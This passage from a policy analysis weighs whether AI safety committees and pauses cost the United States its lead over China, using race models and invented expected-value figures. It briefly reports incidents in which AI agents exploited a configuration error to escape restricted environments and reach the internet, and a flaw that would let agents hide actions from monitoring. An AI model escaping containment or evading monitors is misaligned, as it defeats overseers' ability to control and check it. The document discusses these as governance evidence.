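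The August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early tests of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described the two-week pause. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller ones.

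The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives the pause's start and end dates, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI on how long it lasted.

#### Who ordered them

OpenAI's managers explained these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the August changes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, the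 head of research, as saying that OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to those OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to make, because it concerned a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it as the company's choice, made because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems.

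None of these accounts reports that the committee or the OpenAI Foundation ordered a pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear how often either happens. Amodei announced the delay at Anthropic himself, and his announcement isn't evidence that the Trust required it.

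OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, also played a part. Fortune (2026) reports that it had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. Managers write that policy, so it isn't a check. Fortune adds that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The committee had been able to delay releases since September 2024, but in almost two years that power had evidently not led to a publicly known pause in development.

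The committee may still have influenced these decisions. It could have pressed managers in private, or managers could have acted early because they expected it to object. In either case, the committee would have caused a delay without ordering one, and outsiders would see the same announcements as if it had played no part. A supporter of the rivalry argument needs evidence of that influence, such as minutes or testimony, before blaming the committee for the lost weeks.

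#### The cost of permanent safeguards

OpenAI said that its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the figure varied widely between tasks.

A permanent monitoring requirement like this could delay a developer more than a short pause. If the developer's stock of chips is fixed, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 chips, or about 17%, away from the original work. If progress depended entirely on that work, a year of monitoring would delay it by two months. The real delay should be smaller, because developers don't monitor all their computing and progress also depends on ideas. Still, a critic who counts only pauses could miss the larger delay. As far as the public record shows, managers chose the monitoring too.

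### How much of the lead a pause would use up

Although no published account attributes a pause to a check, a committee could order one in future. The cost to the national lead depends on how long the pause lasts, how much work it stops, and whether Chinese developers also slow down. A simple estimate is

days of lead lost = n × d × w × (1 − r),

where *n* is the number of pauses, *d* is the length of each in days, *w* is the share of American progress that stops, and *r* is the share of the slowdown that Chinese developers match.

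A four-month American lead over China is near the bottom of the range of recent estimates. If one two-week pause stopped all American progress while Chinese progress continued as before, the United States would lose 14 of about 122 days, or a little over 11% of that lead. On an index of AI capability that rises 15 points a year, the loss would be about 0.6 points. The same pause would use up about 6% of an eight-month lead.

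| Case | Days lost | Share of a four-month lead | Index points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One two-week pause that stops all American progress | 14 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Four such pauses in a year | 56 | 46% | 2.3 |
| One pause that stops half of American progress | 7 | 6% | 0.3 |
| One pause that Chinese developers half match | 7 | 6% | 0.3 |
| One pause that Chinese developers match fully | 0 | 0% | 0 |

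The second row supports the rivalry argument most strongly, because repeated pauses are harder to dismiss than a single one. A committee that stopped all work for two weeks each quarter would use up nearly half of a four-month lead within a year, unless developers made up the lost time between pauses. OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths totaled 25 days in 2026, about a fifth of such a lead if all American progress had stopped on those days.

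American AI development didn't stop. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work after its August pause, and other American developers had their own models. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios thought this could put the two companies on different release timelines. OpenAI loses customers from such a difference, but if Anthropic is level with OpenAI, *w* is close to zero for the country as a whole.

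If American competitors pause too, *w* rises towards one and the United States loses more ground to China, unless Chinese developers also slow down. The effect of rivals matching a pause therefore depends on whether those rivals are American or Chinese.

#### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts a day without training as a day of lost progress. The real loss may be smaller, because staff can analyse results or prepare the next run during a pause, and some chips can do other work. It may be larger if engineers need weeks to rebuild their systems before training can restart.

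The formula also doesn't apply directly to a withheld release, because a company can keep improving its technology without releasing it. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public and continue working on its successors, though it would lose sales and outside users would have to wait. A spokesperson said that more models would follow soon.

Assuming a fixed rise of 15 points a year also leaves out the possibility that, with automated research, a two-week pause will mean far more lost progress than it does now.

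The formula counts the delay a safeguard causes but omits the delay it prevents. OpenAI's long August interruption followed an accident. OpenAI says later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but that it had not applied its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs that used tools. If the committee had insisted on that monitoring in June, OpenAI would have spent more on computing and might have avoided weeks of disruption. No public information shows whether the committee asked for it.

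### Better security as a benefit of checks

A lead is worth little if a competitor can steal it. In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called American AI companies the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and sarcastically wrote that the government should immediately nationalise OpenAI. He was mocking the idea that OpenAI could protect the country by keeping its research secret (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the company's secrets.

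Two months later, a RAND study (2024) on the theft of model weights gave the complaint some support. Weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone who has them can run it. The study identified 38 ways to attack a company and recommended measures such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. Companies had not widely adopted these measures, though RAND thought they could within a year. In one kind of attack, an amateur had less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable states had more than an 80% chance.

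These judgements are more than two years old, and the checks have since played some part in improving security. In September 2024 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, finished a 90-day review, and the company said it would act on the results. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, the planned changes included dividing up internal information so that fewer people could see all of it, and hiring more staff for round-the-clock security. The committee therefore helped to tighten security, but it is unknown how much its advice changed, because OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to protect valuable secrets.

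Recent tests suggest that much still needed fixing. During the September pause, OpenAI's own agents found ways out of their restricted environments and onto the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It made this change to contain its own agents, but the change should also make the training system harder for foreign spies to reach.

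Competitors can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers. American agencies and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. Better security around the weights doesn't stop it, so a company has to detect and block the accounts that collect the answers. A committee that delays a release also delays this copying, because outsiders can't query the model until it is released, and this reduces China's benefit from the delay.

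Suppose that a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, and that better security requires a two-week pause. The pause uses 14 days to protect about 122, so by a rough calculation it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 11 percentage points. For an eight-month lead, the threshold is about 6 points. The real thresholds would be higher because a thief would also need enough chips to run the model, and the next American model would restore some of the lead. However, one security improvement can protect many later models, which makes a pause easier to justify. This calculation doesn't support pauses that have nothing to do with security.

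Oversight may also help American companies win customers. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, reports that business and government leaders want assurance that AI is reliable and secure, and calls this a competitive advantage for American AI. It bases the claim on discussions at the council's events, not on sales figures. It also warns that businesses keep exploring Chinese open-weight models no matter how much American developers slow down. A trust or safety committee will attract those businesses only if they believe it makes the product safer and will pay for the added safety.

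### Other ways to protect the lead

Weakening a check can gain, at most, the time that the check would have cost. Other measures could gain more or slow China directly.

Export controls add to the shortage of advanced chips, which is the biggest constraint on Chinese developers, while releasing American models sooner does not affect that shortage. The controls cost American chipmakers sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and smugglers can get around them. The controls also take time to affect new Chinese models, because companies there can keep using the chips they already have.

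Security protects the advances American companies have already made. RAND found that defending against the most capable states would require some measures that were not yet feasible, so companies may need government help with research and threat intelligence. Security is also the alternative most likely to involve a check, because a committee can insist on protection that managers would prefer to postpone.

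More electricity would allow American companies to run more chips. OpenAI planned to build 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, which would use enough electricity to power Germany, according to Quartz. At that scale, a six-month wait for a grid connection could delay a developer far more than a two-week safety review. But power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and people living nearby may object.

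Easier immigration would let American companies hire more of the world's best researchers, some of whom might otherwise work for Chinese competitors. Without careful screening, hiring more foreign staff could make spying easier. But the Rosenbergs, the spies Hetzner mentions in explaining Andreessen's comparison, were American citizens, so hiring only Americans would not eliminate the risk.

People who want weaker checks can answer that the government could take these measures and weaken the checks as well. American developers would gain two more weeks if no committee could stop them, even if the government also restricted chips, built power stations and welcomed researchers. If every week matters, those two weeks are still worth gaining.

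The reply is correct but limited, and it shows that premise 4 is stronger than the rivalry argument needs it to be. The argument's supporters only have to show that the extra time gained by weakening checks is worth what the country gives up to get it, not that weakening checks is the best way to protect the lead.

But the alternatives still affect how much that time matters. If chip controls doubled a four-month lead, a two-week pause would use up about 6% of it instead of 11%. The measures can also conflict. If a committee has been making managers spend more on security, weakening it to save two weeks could make it easier for a competitor to steal the model that the chip controls were meant to keep out of reach.

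## Whether staying ahead justifies removing the checks

Even if falling behind is worse than what the checks prevent, as premise 5 of the rivalry argument claims, a check could still be worth keeping if removing it would add a lot of danger and only slightly improve America's chance of winning. With the invented numbers used below, removing a check is worthwhile only if it raises that chance from 80% to more than about 89%.

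### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of months could be decisive. He compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give a country as large an advantage as the coalition had.

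Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictatorship could do with that power at home. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a revolt. Robots programmed to obey would remove that danger, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence might be the first to become permanent.

Other people who cite the rivalry, including Marc Andreessen, share these fears. Abiri quotes JD Vance as telling the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their "military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities". If they are right about the danger, a check protects nobody if it makes American companies fall behind, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, would have no say over a dangerous system that a Chinese company built first. Even someone who worries more about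 losing control of AI than about Beijing could therefore want the more careful side to stay ahead. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can use some of it for safety, a view that Dario Amodei shares. Aschenbrenner suggests that the country might have to delay by six months in the middle of very rapid progress, and that only a "healthy lead" would make this possible. If a company's managers wanted to carry on, someone else, such as the government or a safety committee, would need the power to order the delay. A country that removed such powers to protect its lead might then be unable to use that lead for safety.

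Aschenbrenner's figures also show how little room there is for delay at present. Recent estimates put the American lead at about four to eight months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it unless Chinese progress slowed too.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model in which teams trade safety for speed. It makes the following assumptions:

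- There are *n* teams, and only the first one to build a powerful AI matters.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which can be anything from 0 to µ with equal probability.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
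- Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster. The number µ is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is large, a weaker team usually can't make up for its lower skill by cutting precautions.

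Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally safe competitor is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* each time it wins instead of losing. The cost is an extra chance of disaster, ε, in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

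*s* = µ / (*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). Halving the enmity between teams (*e*) therefore makes them as safe as halving the number of teams (*n*) would.

In another version, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, and the weaker a team is, the more risk it takes. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes more risk the smaller its advantage Δ over the second-placed team. It chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to complete safety.

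The table applies the formulas to a few cases. The percentages follow from the model's invented scale and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of skill µ | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If everyone's are known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
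| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak team wins by taking big risks.

Less enmity and a wider range of skill both reduce the risk. Information about capability usually increases it, and the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only their own, as in the third row.

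The model partly supports the rivalry argument. A team that takes more precautions than equally capable competitors will tend to lose to them, and a larger lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner says. But the formulas don't depend on which country the teams are in, so competition among four American companies would reduce safety even if China had no AI industry.

The model does not include governance checks. A check would set a minimum safety level that a team's managers couldn't lower. If only one team had this minimum, the others would win more often, but applying it to every team would make the race safer. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. That isn't always true in practice, since better monitoring might have spared OpenAI its long interruption in August 2026.

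### An illustration with numbers

A check could make an American win safer but also less likely. To compare the two effects, suppose that a safe American win is worth 1, a safe Chinese win 0.5 (an enmity of 0.5 in the model's terms) and a disaster 0. Suppose also that a Chinese win carries a 10% risk of disaster. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.

With the check, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster if it does. The expected value is

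0.80 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85.

Without the check, the risk of disaster after an American win rises to 10%. If *p* is the new chance of winning, the expected value is

*p* × 0.90 × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.45*p*.

Removing the check raises the expected value above 0.85 only if *p*, the resulting chance of winning, is above about 89%. If removing it raised that chance to 85%, for example, the expected value would fall to about 0.83, even though the United States would win more often.

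The answer changes with the value of a safe Chinese win.

| Value of a safe Chinese win | Expected value with the check | Chance of winning needed to justify removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.760 | More than 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.805 | More than 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | More than 89% |
| 0.75 | 0.895 | More than 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.922 | No chance is high enough |

If a safe Chinese win is valued at more than about 0.78, removing the check can't be justified, because even a certain American win wouldn't make up for the added risk. Someone who considers a safe Chinese win as bad as a disaster should still support removal only if it adds more than four percentage points to the chance of an American win.

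People have taken both extremes seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might adopt the Cold War reasoning of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Schmidt and Wang had themselves urged Washington to compete harder with China. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. On the scale used here, Compton would have put the value of an enemy's safe win close to 1.

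The result also depends on how much safety the check provides. With a safe Chinese win still worth 0.5, if removing the check raised the American disaster risk from 5% to only 6%, removal would be worthwhile if the chance of winning rose above about 82%. If removal raised the risk to 15%, the United States would have to be certain of winning just to do as well as it would with the check in place.

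Nobody can measure these risks reliably. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large threat to humanity's existence or that they pose none. The illustration therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should keep its safety committee, but it does show that anyone who supports removing the committee has to estimate the safety lost as well as the speed gained.

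#### How often would a short delay change the winner?

A two-week delay to all American progress would use up about 11% of a four-month lead, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the chance of winning by 11 percentage points. If the race has a single finish line, as in the model, the delay changes the winner only when the United States would otherwise have finished less than two weeks ahead. Avoiding one such delay would raise the chance of winning from 80% to 89% only if there were a 9% chance of a finish that close.

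Repeated delays are more dangerous than a single one. Four two-week pauses that stopped all progress would let China win if the United States would otherwise have finished less than eight weeks ahead. That is quite possible with a lead of only a few months, so someone who expects frequent interventions from a committee has a stronger case for weakening it.

The illustration also doesn't distinguish between American companies. If Meta or SpaceXAI built the decisive system, OpenAI's committee would have no more control over it than over a Chinese one. Keeping the committee makes an American win safer only if OpenAI wins or the committee's example leads other companies to take more care.

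### Could both countries end up less safe?

The illustration also assumes that China does not respond. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that if each country removes safeguards to get ahead of the other, both become less secure. He is writing about laws. He opposes the view, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight brings.

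Put that way, the view is too strong for most people to accept. Saving a month might be worth more than a small reduction in risk but less than a large one, so the numbers in the illustration matter.

Abiri divides the dangers by how soon he expects them:

- In the near term, he is most concerned about cyberattacks and disinformation produced on a large scale.
- Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that only a few state laboratories can make now.
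- In the long term, countries could deploy AGI that they can't control because each wants to be first.

None of these dangers stays within one country. A pathogen made with an American or Chinese model could kill people in both countries. Racing also doesn't necessarily leave either side further ahead. Suppose the United States removes the check in the illustration, China also drops its precautions, and the chance of an American win ends up back at 80%. If the disaster risk is now 10% after an American win and 20% after a Chinese one, the expected value falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

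This reply is less persuasive for company checks than for laws. No Chinese developer has a committee like OpenAI's that it could abolish in response. Chinese managers could still test less or drop their own promises, such as DeepSeek's policy of sometimes withholding the parameters of a dangerous model. But they may pay little attention to who sits on an American board.

A defender of the rivalry argument can also say that holding back an American model is pointless if a Chinese company soon publishes one with the same dangerous abilities. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to repair the flaws the model can find, or if companies that sell synthetic DNA use it to improve how they screen orders. How much time they have depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. A check on releases and an American lead can therefore support each other, because the lead provides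 time for this work.

Abiri also argues that good rules often speed up innovation. His evidence for this is harder to apply to a single company's governance. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a 1995 argument by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that more than cover the cost of compliance. An emissions rule normally applies to every car sold in a market, including imports. OpenAI's committee restrains only OpenAI, so its competitors don't face the same limits.

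### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a mistake even under the assumptions of people who favor one. They assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. They also assume that governments are rational, care most about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do.

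On those assumptions, an American project would frighten China as much as a Chinese project would frighten the United States. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

1. China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
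2. China does not know how close the American project is. This is unlikely, because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
3. China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But the race would then be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. The United States won't keep its lead if China can steal the results, but China has more reason to attack if it can't steal them.

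Racing would also make it harder to keep control of the technology. A military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so quickly that other countries had no time to respond. But the researchers responsible for controlling the AI would have equally little time. If they failed, the country that built it would have no defense against a system more powerful than any army.

#### A trust dilemma

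Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. Their numerical example, applied here to the United States and China, gives these values:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States holds back | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
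| The United States races | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *q* that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With so much to gain from mutual restraint, the two governments could cooperate even with imperfect ways of checking on each other.

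That conclusion depends on the low value given to being the only country that races. If that value were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about whether being the only country with superintelligence is better than nobody having it. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to break a treaty and gain a decisive advantage would be too great. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face war, lose control of the system or lose its own democracy.

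They also explain why a rational government might race anyway. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would hold back by the same reasoning.

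One way to avoid the trap is to reject its assumption that AI will give a country a sudden and decisive military and economic advantage. Someone who expects a gradual advantage has less reason to fear that competing will start a war, but also less reason to worry about a two-week delay, because a country that falls slightly behind has time to catch up.

Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project's size to make it easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work, but admit this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

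*The Manhattan Trap* is about governments, and a committee at OpenAI can't make Washington and Beijing trust each other. The committee could be useful once the two governments had an agreement, because someone inside each company would have to stop the work. Katzke and Futerman list outside auditors as one means of verification, but auditors can only report a violation, not end it. A law could also create the power to stop work, so the committee isn't necessarily indispensable, but this is a reason to keep it until such a law exists.

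### Could the argument start the race it describes?

Other writers share Arbel and Tokson's concern that talk of a race could start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who found that governments in the twentieth century failed to deal with threats to humanity because they treated those threats as matters of national defence. Rendall and colleagues warn that Washington could provoke Beijing into racing.

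Chinese responses give this concern some support. The Foreign Ministry and the Global Times both reacted angrily to Amodei's slowdown plan, so Chinese officials and state media evidently notice how Americans talk about AI. There is less evidence that this talk has changed what Beijing spends or builds.

The rivalry has also not stopped the two governments from talking. On 25 September 2026, twelve days after President Trump rejected a slowdown, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular exchange with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

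The agreement is evidence that the two countries can cooperate even while they talk of winning. That doesn't mean either will slow down, since governments can discuss accidents while competing as hard as before. But a channel for reporting incidents could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

Removing a check from an American company would probably provoke China less than a national superintelligence project or tighter chip controls. Beijing might not react at all to a change in OpenAI's charter, though it would be more likely to react to a public campaign that presented the change as necessary to defeat China.

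Rendall and colleagues point out that the rivals still have an interest in each other's safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American companies or the US government could similarly share ways to keep AI under control. That would lower the risk of disaster if China won, without slowing American developers.

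### Who would hold the power after an American win?

Aschenbrenner bases part of his case on not knowing what the right values are. He writes in Situational Awareness that this is why he believes in freedom and democracy, and that people should put their faith in "mechanisms of error correction", experimentation and competition. A body that can overrule a powerful founder is one such mechanism. Removing it to keep an unaccountable government from winning would give up some of the error correction that winning is meant to protect.

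Katzke and Futerman make the same point about the whole country. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over other Americans. Those people, who might run a company, a government project or part of the national security establishment, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. Amadori and colleagues also note that the winner of the race might not remain stable internally.

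The illustration left out the danger of a founder's power by giving a safe American win a value of 1 with or without the check. Suppose a safe win is worth only 0.95 if nobody can overrule the winning company's founder. Removing the check would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning to about 99%. If a safe win without the check is worth only 0.9, even certainty of winning would not justify removing it. Someone who sees no danger in a founder's power can leave the value at 1, but many people who fear a Chinese dictator would find that hard to justify.

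One reply is that an American founder must obey the courts and Congress, while the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party don't face independent courts or competitive elections. This is a good reason to prefer an American win, but it is less reassuring if the technology is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, because a court order can do little to restrain someone who can defeat an army. The government might take control of the technology before that point, but the danger would then come from whoever controlled the government's system.

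Another reply is that voters did not choose the OpenAI Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, so these bodies are not very accountable either. That is true, and a reason for more public oversight of both. But an unelected body can still limit someone else's power. OpenAI's committee can halt a release but cannot use the model for its own purposes, so giving it a veto does not simply transfer the company's power to the committee.

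The present checks might also fail in a serious conflict, given OpenAI's shared directors and the voting power of Anthropic's founders. A check that managers can easily get round offers little protection against them, but it also barely slows them down, so removing it would do little to help the United States stay ahead of China.
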